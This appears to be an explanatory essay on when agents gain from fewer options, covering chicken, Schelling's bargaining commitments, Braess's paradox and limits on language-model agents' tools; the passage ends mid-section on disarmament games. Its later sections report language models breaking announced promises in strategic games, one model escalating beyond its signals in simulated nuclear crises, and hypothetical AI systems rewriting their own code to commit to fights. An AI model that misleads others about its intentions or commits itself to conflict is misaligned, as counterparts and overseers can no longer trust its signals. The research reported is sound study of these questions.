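# When AI agents do better with fewer options available

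## Why an extra option should never hurt, and what that assumes

A traveller with the road to herself is no worse off when a second route opens. But in the game of chicken, where two cars race at each other and the first driver to turn aside loses, a driver can benefit from becoming unable to swerve.

Decision theory studies how an agent with given aims should choose. One of its general principles, which applies to the traveller's case, is that adding an option never makes an agent worse off. The principle has a very short proof, and many arguments in economics and political philosophy start from it. But it has exceptions in which an agent, or someone with a stake in what the agent does, gets a better result after the agent loses an option. These exceptions now matter in practice to people who build AI agents and have to decide what to let them do.

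An option is an action an agent can take at a given moment, and the menu is the set of all its options at that moment. A restriction is any removal of options from the menu, by the agent itself or by someone else. The agent may be a person, a firm, a chess program or a language-model agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer step by step. A language-model agent gets most of its options through tools, which are functions it can call, such as a search or a file editor. Tools and options do not match one to one, because a single file editor gives an agent as many options as there are edits to make. Removing the editor also changes little if the agent can still alter the same files by typing commands.

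### The principle and its proof

Let A and B be menus such that everything in A is also in B, and let u(x) be the value of option x to the agent. Monotonicity of options is the claim that

$$\max_{x \in A} u(x) \le \max_{x \in B} u(x) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B.$$

If set B includes every option in set A, the best option in B is worth at least as much as the best option in A, because the best option in A is also in B.

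Suppose the traveller cares only about time and can take a 40-minute train or a 55-minute bus. Adding a ferry can't make her trip longer, because she can still take the train if the ferry takes 70 minutes, and she saves ten minutes if it takes 30. Elster starts from the same presumption in *Ulysses Revisited*, a study of why people bind themselves. He writes that it would seem nobody could have a motive for discarding options, and that in most of everyday life nobody does.

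The traveller knows what she wants, and the case for options gets stronger when she does not. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a set of opportunities and later pick a single item from it. Such a person never ranks a set below one of its own subsets, and may rank two sets combined strictly above each of them. That second feature cannot arise with one fixed u, because the best item in the combined set already belongs to one of the two. It arises when people do not yet know their future tastes. In the notation that Sadowski uses for Kreps's result, the value of a menu A is

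$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \pi(s) \max_{x \in A} u_s(x),$$

where each s is a state of taste the person may turn out to be in, π(s) is the weight on that state, and u_s gives the value of the options in it.

Suppose the traveller must buy Friday's ticket on Monday. If she is tired on Friday, the train will be worth 10 to her and the ferry 4; if she is rested, the figures swap. She thinks the two equally likely. A ticket for either one alone is then worth 7, but a ticket valid on both is worth 10 because she can choose on Friday. Monotonicity still holds here, since adding an option never lowers the best value available in each state.

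The formula does not account for agents that would rather not have an option. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended the analysis to agents that in some contingencies prefer commitment, meaning a restriction they place on their own later choices and cannot undo when the time comes.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof works only under four assumptions. Nobody else reacts to which options the agent has. The agent chooses using the same preferences by which the result is judged. Comparing options uses no resources, and the agent estimates the value of every option without error.

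The assumption about preferences is easy to miss because the same symbol, u, stands for both what the agent maximises and how the theorist measures the agent's success. The two can differ. For example, someone who orders dessert and later regrets it ranks the options differently afterwards than when ordering, and a menu without the dessert may leave them better off by the later ranking.

Comparing options takes time once the traveller has to look up the ferry. If she spends five minutes on the timetable and finds that the crossing takes 70 minutes, she has lost five minutes to an option she did not take. She could have skipped the timetable only if she had some quick way of knowing that looking was pointless. *Harmful Options* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the extreme case, in which anyone could write an invincible chess program in one line of code if its only legal move were the winning one.

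A reader of *Harmful Options* objected that computing effort is not the only reason extra options can hurt. Adding a second tiger to a blind choice between a lady and a tiger behind closed doors lowers the chance of finding the lady from a half to a third, even if choosing takes no effort. The objection is sound unless the chooser knows which door is new, since she can then ignore it and keep her even odds. The extra door does harm because she cannot tell it from the others, so she overestimates its value and sometimes opens it.

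### When others can see the menu

The remaining assumption, that nobody reacts, needs a little game theory. In a strategic game each player has a menu, and what each player gets depends on what all of them choose. With two players, a payoff table shows the whole game. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet holds two numbers, the first for the row player and the second for the column player. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, explain the format with this small table:

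| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | 3, 7 | −2, 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Here the row player does better with T than with B in either column (5 against 3, and −1 against −2), so she plays T. The column player's best response to T is R, which gives him 1 instead of 0. The only equilibrium is therefore (T, R), in which the row player gets −1.

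If the row player loses T and the column player sees that it is gone, she has to play B. His best response to B is L, so the payoffs become 3 for her and 7 for him. She gains 4 and he gains 6, even though T was better for her than B whatever he did. Monotonicity still holds within each column, so T would be worth having if he were going to play L regardless. The proof doesn't cover cases where removing an action changes which column he plays.

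In a strictly competitive game such as chess, where whatever is better for one player is worse for the other, no player can reach a better equilibrium by losing an action. A player's equilibrium payoff in such a game equals the most she can guarantee herself against the worst possible reply. That guarantee is a maximum over her own menu, so by monotonicity a smaller menu cannot raise it. The gain in the table was possible only because the two players' interests partly coincide.

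Velleman's *Against the Right to Die*, first published in 1992, argues that an option can harm people even if they always choose what is best for them. One example is a night cashier's ability to open the shop's safe. The cashier would know to open it at gunpoint, but having the combination is what makes him worth robbing. He can be right to open the safe and still consistently wish that he had never been able to.

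Another of Velleman's cases, a dinner invitation, raises a different difficulty. Before the invitation, the guest was absent from the host's table by default. Afterwards she can come or refuse, but she can no longer stay away without refusing. The new menu therefore doesn't contain the old one, so the theorem doesn't apply, although anyone would describe the invitation as an extra option. One could defend monotonicity against most counterexamples in this way, by describing outcomes finely enough, but then very few additions in real life would count as additions.

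### Whose gain

Monotonicity concerns the value of a menu to the agent who chooses from it. Often the agent acts on behalf of another person or an organisation, called its principal. The cashier's principal is the shop owner, and a safe that the cashier cannot open helps them both, because it protects the cashier from robbery and the owner from loss.

An agent's interests can differ from those of the principal it acts for, so a restriction may help the principal even when extra options never hurt the agent. A travel agent who earns a commission gains when a more expensive hotel joins the list, and will book it. That choice serves the agent's interests, but the client pays more for a room he did not need. Options can also affect third parties, as when the neighbours of a new road hear the traffic whether or not the drivers save time. A claim that fewer options are better is therefore incomplete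 unless it specifies who benefits. For a language-model agent, the principal is usually a user or a company, and a rule that stops the agent from deleting a database may protect the company and its customers while leaving the agent able to finish fewer tasks.

### The dispute over more choice

In political philosophy, John Rawls relied on this principle in *A Theory of Justice*. He asked what rules people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society, and held that they would want a larger share of liberty because nobody has to use the extra. Annegarn's *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement* quotes him as saying "nor does a person suffer from greater liberty". Gerald Dworkin's *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) attacks that assumption. Green's *Dworkin on choice* (2012) summarizes the reply to Rawls, which is that everyone else gets the liberty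 too, so a person can object to it without ever meaning to use it.

Dworkin first set aside the easy counterexamples. A bettor does not want more horses in the race, because each one lowers the odds of picking the winner, and no one doubts that a ruinously expensive choice is bad. The interesting cases hold other things equal and concern the effects of having a choice at all. Choosing takes time and causes worry. Once people know they could have acted, others can hold them responsible for not acting. Family and neighbours can pressure them. A new option may also change the old ones, as divorce changes marriage even for couples who never consider it.

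Annegarn applies these points to parents who could pay to improve their child's genes. Parents who don't want the procedure still lose something when clinics begin to offer it, because other people can now ask them to justify not improving their child. Most of the drawbacks Dworkin describes depend on other people, so the assumption that nobody reacts rules them out. Dworkin gave them as examples and did not claim that choice is generally bad. He thought a person's life is their own partly because their choices shaped it.

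Yudkowsky attributes the harm more to the chooser. He argues that an ideally rational agent should never regret an extra option, but that an agent with limited computing power can, and a human can in many more ways. His test case is Newcomb's Problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in box B only if it foresaw that the player would leave box A, which holds a small sum. A player who can take only box B gets the prize. If both boxes are available, Yudkowsky's ideal agent still takes only B and loses nothing. Many decision theorists recommend taking both, since nothing the player does now can change the contents. A player who follows their advice has good reason to want box A made unavailable. So even the claim about ideal agents depends on a theory of ideal choice, and the predictor, like the robber, reacts to the chooser. Yudkowsky limits the claim to very idealised agents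 or situations, so the cashier's case need not contradict it.

Schmidt's *Do We Have Too Much Choice?*, published in *Economics and Philosophy*, grants that single options can hurt but rejects the view that extra choice stops mattering at about the level that well-off people in rich liberal countries now enjoy. Schmidt argues that choice, like money, is useful as a means to whatever a person later turns out to want, which is close to Kreps's reasoning about flexibility. The experimental evidence for harm is also thin. A review of 50 studies of "choice overload", the idea that long menus make people choose worse or feel worse, found an average effect of virtually zero, with some studies showing harm and others benefit. Most of that research concerns shopping and measures short-term effects. It cannot show that long menus never hurt, since an average near zero can hide real effects in both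 directions, but it is poor support for a general case against choice.

The theorem depends only on what the agent ends up with, so it doesn't require choice to have value for its own sake. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson, 2020) presents a paradox for the view that choice has such value.

Schmidt's remedy for an unwieldy menu is to add the option of letting an expert make the choice or shorten the list. This works well when the problem is the effort of comparing options or errors in estimating their value, but it helps much less when other people cause the harm. Velleman points out that asking someone whether she would like an invitation puts her in much the same position as inviting her. Similarly, a cashier who can decide each night whether to know the safe's combination is still a worthwhile target for robbers.

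## Chicken: gaining by giving up the option to swerve

The cashier is safer without the safe's combination only if robbers know that he lacks it. A driver in the game of chicken depends on the other driver's knowledge in the same way, and the game is small enough to calculate what each of them gains or loses. At the last moment each driver either swerves or drives on, with these payoffs:

| | Swerve | Drive on |
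|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Drive on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, the row driver drives on and the column driver swerves, and in the other the roles are reversed. But the rules treat the drivers alike, so two strangers cannot know which equilibrium to expect.

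There is also an equilibrium in which both behave alike, by randomising. Suppose the other driver drives on with probability p. A driver then expects

$$\text{swerve: } -p \qquad\qquad \text{drive on: } (1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p.$$

Randomising makes sense only if swerving and driving on are worth the same, which happens at p = 0.1. So each drives on one time in ten, they crash in 1% of races, and each expects −0.1. When only one driver swerves, one loses exactly what the other wins, so a crash is the only outcome that lowers the pair's combined payoff. Drivers who behave alike must therefore each expect −10 times the 1% probability of a crash, which is again −0.1.

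### Throwing away the steering wheel

Now suppose the row driver throws her steering wheel out of the window, and the column driver sees this before he decides. Her only remaining option is to drive on. He gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he doesn't, so he swerves, and she gets 1 instead of −0.1.

Most of this gain comes from the other driver, whose payoff falls from −0.1 to −1. Their combined payoff still rises because the crash can no longer happen, which also benefits anyone else it would have hurt. In the previous section's table, both players gained when the row player lost an option. Here the restriction helps the driver who makes it and the bystanders but hurts the other driver.

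Her whole gain of 1.1 comes from the change in what he does. If he doesn't see that her wheel is gone, and still drives straight one time in ten, she wins 1 in nine races out of ten and loses 10 in the tenth. That averages −0.1, exactly what she had before. But her secret commitment raises crashes from 1% of races to 10% and lowers his expected payoff to −1.9.

Timing matters as much as visibility. If he has already thrown his own wheel away, she should keep hers and swerve. If both can throw their wheels away at the same moment, each has to guess what the other will do, and the decision whether to commit becomes a game of chicken itself. Two commitments mean a crash. A single commitment gives 1 to the driver who made it and −1 to the other. If neither commits, they play the original game, which is worth −0.1 to each. Let q be the probability that the other driver commits. A driver is indifferent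 between committing and holding back when

$$1 - 11q = -q - 0.1(1-q),$$

which gives q = 1.1/10.1, or about 0.109. Each driver then expects 1 − 11q, or about −0.198. They crash if both commit, which has probability q² ≈ 0.0119, or if neither commits and they crash in the game that follows, which adds 0.01(1 − q)² ≈ 0.0079. The total is 1.98%, and −10 times that is −0.198, as the check requires.

So being able to commit nearly doubles both the crashes and the expected loss. The ability to remove an option is itself an option, and these two drivers would be better off if neither had it. The commitment stage also has two asymmetric equilibria, in which one driver commits and the other holds back. If custom or luck determines which driver commits, nobody crashes.

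### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling made the general argument in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which considers situations where both sides would prefer any of a range of deals to no deal. Each side gives way only if it thinks the other won't, and each knows that the other could retreat a little further and still prefer a deal to none. Nothing in the situation determines which deal they reach. A side can therefore gain by making its own retreat impossible because, as Schelling put it, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". The essay became chapter 2 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of a book on game theory, and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

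His main example is a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer can still pay $18,000, but the penalty makes that worse for him than walking away, so the bet has the same effect as removing the option.

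Schelling also saw how the seller could get around the bet. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer them a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. Most contractual commitments have this weakness, because the other side can negotiate with the third party instead. They hold to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or there are too many third parties to deal with.

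He also described what happens when both sides commit at the same time. If people bargain by letter, and a signed offer binds its writer before it arrives, both may sign incompatible offers and end with no sale. A bargainer who cannot be reached has an advantage if the other side knows it. The other side cannot deter someone who will never hear of its commitment, so it has to hold back.

A principal can get the same advantage by restricting an agent. If a board authorises its buyer to spend up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the buyer cannot offer more. Schelling thought that union leaders did something similar when they stirred up their members before wage talks, and that American diplomats gained from negotiating under laws that Congress would not have time to change. These are illustrations, and he admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator uses such a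 tactic deliberately. Each tactic also risks binding one side to terms the other cannot accept.

### How clearly the other side must see

So far, the column driver has either seen the commitment perfectly or missed it altogether. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) examined the case in between, where the second player observes the first player's move with slight noise, and found that even this much noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

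The small table in the previous section shows how this can happen. The row player gained there by visibly giving up T, because the column player then replied with L. Now suppose that he misreads which options she has one time in a hundred, and that both of them expect her to give up T. He will play L whatever he sees, because he will treat any sign that she still has T as an error. But then she should keep T and get 5, so the expectation that she will give it up is wrong. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one from the game without commitment, where she gets −1.

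Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. In the small table, with an error rate of 1%, she gives up T about 93% of the time. He plays L whenever T seems to be gone, and about two times in three when it seems to be there. She earns about 2.98, compared with 3 when he sees perfectly. The noise no longer ruins the commitment because she sometimes keeps T, which gives him a reason to pay attention to what he sees.

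Experimental evidence favours the reply. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's example, each with a signal of different quality, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also found that when the second mover can pay for a more precise signal, there is an equilibrium with randomising that preserves the full value of commitment.

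Noise works differently in chicken. The row driver driving on while the column driver swerves is an equilibrium even without commitment, so noise cannot rule it out. Noise also cannot rule out the column driver driving on while she swerves, but that outcome requires him to be completely certain that she will give way. If he is, he will assume he was mistaken when he sees her throw away the steering wheel, and she will have to swerve. Otherwise, he prefers to swerve as soon as he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will drive on. Suppose he thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of her throwing the wheel away, and that he misperceives what she does one time in a hundred. Seeing the wheel go raises that 1% to 50%, so he swerves.

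### Giving up some options and keeping others

A driver with only two options has no choice left after giving one up, but players with more options can commit partially. In models by Renou (2009) and by Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009), players first remove any of their own options they like, then play the game with those that remain. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, explain that players in these models could commit to a single action but typically keep several, because the extra ones let them credibly threaten anyone who deviates from the expected play. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), which builds on Renou's two-stage game, points out that ruling out some threats can also encourage other players to cooperate.

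Those players choose freely what to give up. In any two-player game, a leader with that freedom, who can commit to any mixture of actions, gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the game played simultaneously. Von Stengel and Zamir proved this result, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives it as a reason designers of learning systems often put one party in the leader's role.

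Bizzotto and colleagues show that a leader who cannot decline to commit can end up worse off than with no commitment. In one of their examples, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the leader must first publicly commit to one of two ranges. One runs from 1/8 to 1/3. The other covers all remaining amounts and also includes 1/8. It therefore contains 5/11, which is what each firm would produce if neither could commit. Suppose both firms expect the leader to produce only 1/8 if she picks the wider range. The follower would then produce so much that the leader would want to respond with an amount between 1/8 and 1/3, which the wider range excludes, and her best available choice would be 1/8. To avoid this, she picks the narrow range and produces 1/3. Her profit is about 0.081, compared with 0.124 without any commitment and 0.4 with full commitment. The game also has a second equilibrium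 in which she earns 0.124, so she is worse off only if the firms settle on the first. A leader who could decline to pick a range would avoid that risk.

How much does a little commitment usually help? Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, took up this question for security patrols, where an attacker can watch the defender for weeks before acting. The defender can build a reputation for how often she does things that the attacker can tell apart, but not for how she chooses between things that look the same from outside. His example has the defender choosing rows:

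| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the defender plays a, her best row in both columns. The attacker answers with B, and she gets 2. If the attacker can observe everything, the defender can commit to playing a and b half the time each, which makes A a best reply and gives her 6.5. Now suppose the attacker can't tell a from b, or c from d. A promise to play b is then not credible, because a gives her more and the attacker wouldn't see the difference. She can still commit to playing each pair half the time. In her best equilibrium, she plays a and d equally often, the attacker plays A and B equally often, and she gets 3.5. She has no reason to swap d for c, since both give her 2.5 on average.

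Conitzer then generated 1,000 games for each data point, with random payoffs, and divided the defender's rows evenly among a varying number of visibly different groups. Going from one group to two gave the defender most of the value of full commitment. Adding distinctions never hurt her, but his method always selects the equilibrium that is best for her, so it could not have detected the kind of harm that Bizzotto and colleagues describe. The results from random games also don't show how much distinctions matter in any particular game. Conitzer constructed some games in which two groups give the defender nearly the full value of commitment, and others in which she gets almost nothing if she lacks a single distinction.

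### Racing to commit first

If being first is worth so much, each driver has a reason to commit earlier. Suppose the drivers get several chances to throw their wheels away, one after another, with both deciding at the same moment each time. Let v be what each expects if neither commits at the current chance. The calculation for a single chance carries over, and each driver commits with probability

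$$q = \frac{1-v}{10-v} \quad\text{and expects}\quad 1 - 11q.$$

Setting v to 0 reproduces the original game, and setting it to −0.1 gives the commitment stage above. Adding an earlier chance to commit lowers the expected payoff from −0.198 to about −0.292. With more and more such chances, the expected payoff approaches −1, the payoff for swerving while the other driver goes straight, and the probability of a crash approaches 10%.

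Daniel Kokotajlo described a broader version of the danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), which considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse for it, however the threat arose. Among agents like this, whoever commits first can largely control those who commit later. An agent counts as later if it learns of the other's commitment while it can still adapt, regardless of their order in time.

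The harm comes from committing before thinking carefully. In his example, two advanced AI systems each reflect briefly on game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair split. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demands as bullying, and their earlier changes commit them both to fighting.

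One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that they will weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of committing early, and that the pressure to be early will make them commit sooner than is good for the group. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI system could make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, that others could verify this more easily than a human promise, and that concern for its reputation might restrain it less. A third objection is that a system gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments and be harmless. He hopes so but would not rely on it. He doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he says he isn't certain the problem is a big one. The repeated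 game of chicken supports his concern about earlier commitment, but only if the drivers have no way to settle who goes first.

A natural remedy is to let commitments depend on each other. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces one form of this to Tennenholtz (2004), in which players submit programs that can read one another. In chicken, each driver could submit the program "swerve if the other program is a copy of this one, and otherwise drive on". Two copies both swerve and get 0 each. A driver who submits anything else faces a car that drives on, and gets −1 at best, so neither driver gains by changing programs. But two drivers with the same intentions and slightly different code would crash, much like the two AI systems with different ideas of fairness. The programs also need to read each other reliably, and *Conditional Recall* notes that the other side may be able to inspect only part of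 the code, or the owner may change it afterwards.

Committing first is generally still an advantage when commitments can be conditional. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) find this in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, which studies irrevocable programs whose behaviour can depend on other players' programs, as is possible with contracts that run automatically on a blockchain. In one game, a player decides whether to hand over a coin, and the other can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Ordinarily the threat isn't credible, so the coin's owner keeps it. If the other player can install a program that retaliates automatically, the owner hands it over. Some games are unaffected by such commitments, for instance those in which the usual outcome is already everyone's favourite, but Chicken is affected because each driver wants the other to swerve.

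### Resolve without removal

Some philosophers argue that a rational agent doesn't need to give up the option to swerve. David Gauthier held that if a disposition is worth having, it can be rational to act on it even when the act leaves the agent worse off. Edward McClennen called an agent resolute if it carries out a plan because it has adopted that plan, even when it would choose differently if deciding afresh. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside another player's prediction of the agent.

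In the chicken table, the row driver can gain without giving up the option to swerve. If she is firmly disposed to drive on and the column driver can tell, he swerves and she gets 1. He swerves because he expects her to drive on, and a missing steering wheel is just very good evidence that she will. He needs less evidence than that, since swerving is already as good for him as driving on if he thinks there is a 10% chance that she will drive on.

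To be resolute, she must keep driving straight even if he does too, accepting −10 when she could still swerve and get −1. A driver without a steering wheel no longer has that choice. If she would swerve at that point, and he can predict her well, he will drive on from the start. If both drivers are resolute and both can tell, they crash just as two drivers without steering wheels would, so resolve alone doesn't solve commitment races.

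An advantage of resolving not to swerve over removing the option is that resolve can be more selective. A driver could resolve never to give way to someone who has thrown the wheel away on purpose, so that nobody gains by doing it. If she always gives way to such drivers, she gets −1 per race. If her refusal deters a driver from throwing the wheel away, they play the original game and her expected payoff is −0.1. If the driver does it anyway, they crash and she gets −10. So she does better by refusing only if it deters more than ten drivers for every one it fails to deter. She could make an exception for drivers whose steering has failed by accident, but then others would have a reason to fake accidents.

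The claim therefore holds for an agent that is fully resolved and that others can read. It fits Yudkowsky's view, from the previous section, that an ideally rational agent should never regret an extra option. When others can read an agent only in part, removing its option to swerve is still more convincing evidence that it won't swerve. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* treats frozen weights, model parameters that training no longer changes, as machine learning's counterpart to a credible commitment. Freezing the weights prevents retraining, but a language model can still act differently when given a different prompt, so anyone relying on its disposition needs to know what else it will read.

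### Language models that promise and then choose

A driver who announces that she will drive on can still swerve. Game theorists call such an announcement cheap talk because it isn't binding and making it doesn't directly change her payoff. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models do what they announce. The study tested nine models on six games, in groups of three to five players. One game was the Volunteer's Dilemma, which is similar to chicken. A volunteer gets 0, everyone else gets 1 if at least one player volunteers, and all get −5 if nobody does.

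Each model read the rules and every player's public announcement, including its own, and then chose its action in private. The researchers assigned the announcements and tested every distinct combination. They sampled each decision five times and used the most common answer. On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of cases, and group size made little difference.

When a model could gain by breaking its promise without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when its gain would come at the group's expense. A second model graded the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the models, that reasoning showed little or no recognition that they were breaking a promise, though they may have noticed without writing it down. The overall rate of promise-breaking also reflects the design, because the models did not choose their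 promises, and the complete set of combinations included many that no self-interested player would want to keep.

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had groups of five models play ten rounds. In each round, every model planned privately, announced an action, and then acted. No model was honest or dishonest across the board. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but broke 61.9% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma. GPT-5.2 broke about 10% in the first round of that dilemma and more than 30% a few rounds later. When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others didn't, which led to payoff gaps that lasted through all ten rounds. Schelling had imagined a population in which only some people regard "cross my heart" as binding. He thought the believers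 would have the advantage, but only if everyone knew who they were, and nothing identifies which models from different companies treat their announcements as binding.

An agent's record of doing what it signals when stakes are low may be a poor guide to what it will do when they are higher. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. An opponent who had learned to trust its signals early in a crisis would often have been misled as the crisis escalated.

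Messages can still be useful without binding anyone. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small models play repeated games, including one with the same order of payoffs as chicken. In that game, when the models could exchange a one-sentence message before each round, their rate of switching back and forth between actions fell by 51.6 percentage points and their payoffs rose. However, the crash in this game was mild, with a payoff of 0 compared with 1 for giving way alone.

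The opposite happened when the stakes were higher. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of the same model against each other in 379 one-shot chicken scenarios about dangers such as military escalation. Exchanging non-binding messages raised the crash rate from 6% to 26%, and describing a binding contract raised it to 38%. When told that the other side would swerve, models often drove straight on. This is the best response to a driver who will swerve, but the copies crashed when both reasoned this way.

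This experiment comes closer than the promise experiments to testing irrevocable moves, but the contract existed only in the prompt. Both models could still drive on, and in more than a third of the scenarios both did. The contract also covered the wrong option. In Schelling's argument, a driver gains by giving up "swerve", but the prompt told these models that the other side had given up "drive on". To test his argument, an experimenter would have to disable swerving for one model, let the second model verify this, and count how often the second model swerves.

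## Roads and weapons: when every player loses an option

A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel gains because the other driver then does better to swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player's restriction has no such effect. The name comes from a story about two suspects who can each testify against the other, but the same payoffs arise wherever two sides can each take advantage of the other:

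| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives each player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 1. If an outside authority removes "defect" from both, each gets 2. But if only one player loses the option, the other still defects and gets 3, while the player who lost it falls from 1 to 0.

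In chicken, a driver gained nothing from losing her steering wheel if the other driver didn't see it happen. Here, two players who can only cooperate get 2 each even if neither knows that the other is restricted. They need only something that restricts them both, such as a law or a physical barrier.

### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's journey longer. In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through one of two towns, A or B. The road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes T/100 minutes. Because the busier route is slower, drivers split evenly, with 2,000 on each route, and every journey takes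 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now a link road opens from A to B, so short that driving along it takes almost no time. The first driver to try it uses both of the roads that can get congested, and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow. If x drivers use the link and the rest still split evenly, each congestible road carries 2,000 + x/2 cars, and the journey times are

$$\text{link: } 40 + \frac{x}{100} \qquad\qquad \text{either old route: } 65 + \frac{x}{200}.$$

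The link is faster even when all 4,000 drivers use it, so they all do, and each journey takes 80 minutes. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a driver who gives up the link alone and returns to an old route is worse off, at 85 minutes, but closing the link to everyone cuts each journey to 65 minutes.

The price of anarchy measures the harm from uncoordinated driving. It is the total travel time when drivers choose their own routes, divided by the lowest total a planner could achieve on the same roads. If each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, as it is here, the ratio never exceeds 4/3. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that this bound holds for any network and any number of drivers. The bound rises to about 1.63 if travel time grows with the square of traffic, and to about 1.90 if it grows with the cube.

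The 4/3 bound also means that closing roads can cut total travel time by at most a quarter. A planner could always leave a road empty, so no closure can beat the planner's best total. In the example, closing the link cuts travel time by 19%. With 4,500 drivers, closing it would cut each trip from 90 minutes to 67.5, which is exactly a quarter.

The link does harm only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. With 2,000, it shortens the journey from 55 minutes to 40. Above 9,000, nobody uses it because the congestible roads have become slower than the 45-minute ones. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) found a similar pattern in a model of the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Up to about 37,000 trips an hour, the price of anarchy was exactly 1, so closing a road could not have helped. It rose above 1 at intermediate levels and fell back towards 1 in very heavy traffic.

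A planner who could direct every driver would keep the link open and send 500 of the 4,000 along it. Those 500 would need 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of about 64.7, only 19 seconds better than with the link closed. Unless all the drivers took turns using it, 3,500 would be worse off than if it were closed. In this example, closing the link achieves almost as much as central control could, without requiring anyone to follow instructions.

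Knowing which roads to close is much harder in a large network. In *On the Severity of Braess's Paradox* (2006), Tim Roughgarden proved that, even with travel times as simple as these, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better result than leaving every road open. The proof assumes that a large family of problems is as hard as computer scientists believe. The result concerns guarantees for all possible networks, so a city can still find a helpful closure by simulating its own roads.

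Some remedies are milder than closing a road. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, studied slowing roads down deliberately. A delay that starts only when a road gets crowded can discourage crowding, and it adds no travel time if drivers respond to it. With two parallel roads, their best scheme lowers the worst-case price of anarchy from 4/3 to about 1.19. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, changed the drivers' objectives instead of the roads. They trained artificial agents to learn how much weight to give each other's losses, and this left every agent better off on a Braess network and in a prisoner's dilemma.

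Braess's paradox occurs in laboratory experiments with people. In *Choice of Routes in Congested Traffic Networks* (2009), Rapoport, Kugler, Dugar and Gisches paid participants according to their travel costs. As participants gained experience with a network that included the extra link, they converged on the worse equilibrium, even though their earnings fell sharply. The researchers had designed the network to produce the paradox, so we can't infer from the experiment how often real cities contain such a road.

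### Disarming in turns

A city can close a road to everyone at once, but two armed states have no higher authority that could disarm them both. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) studied what such states can do by themselves. In their model, two players take turns permanently giving up options. When one declines to give up any more, they play the game with the options that remain.

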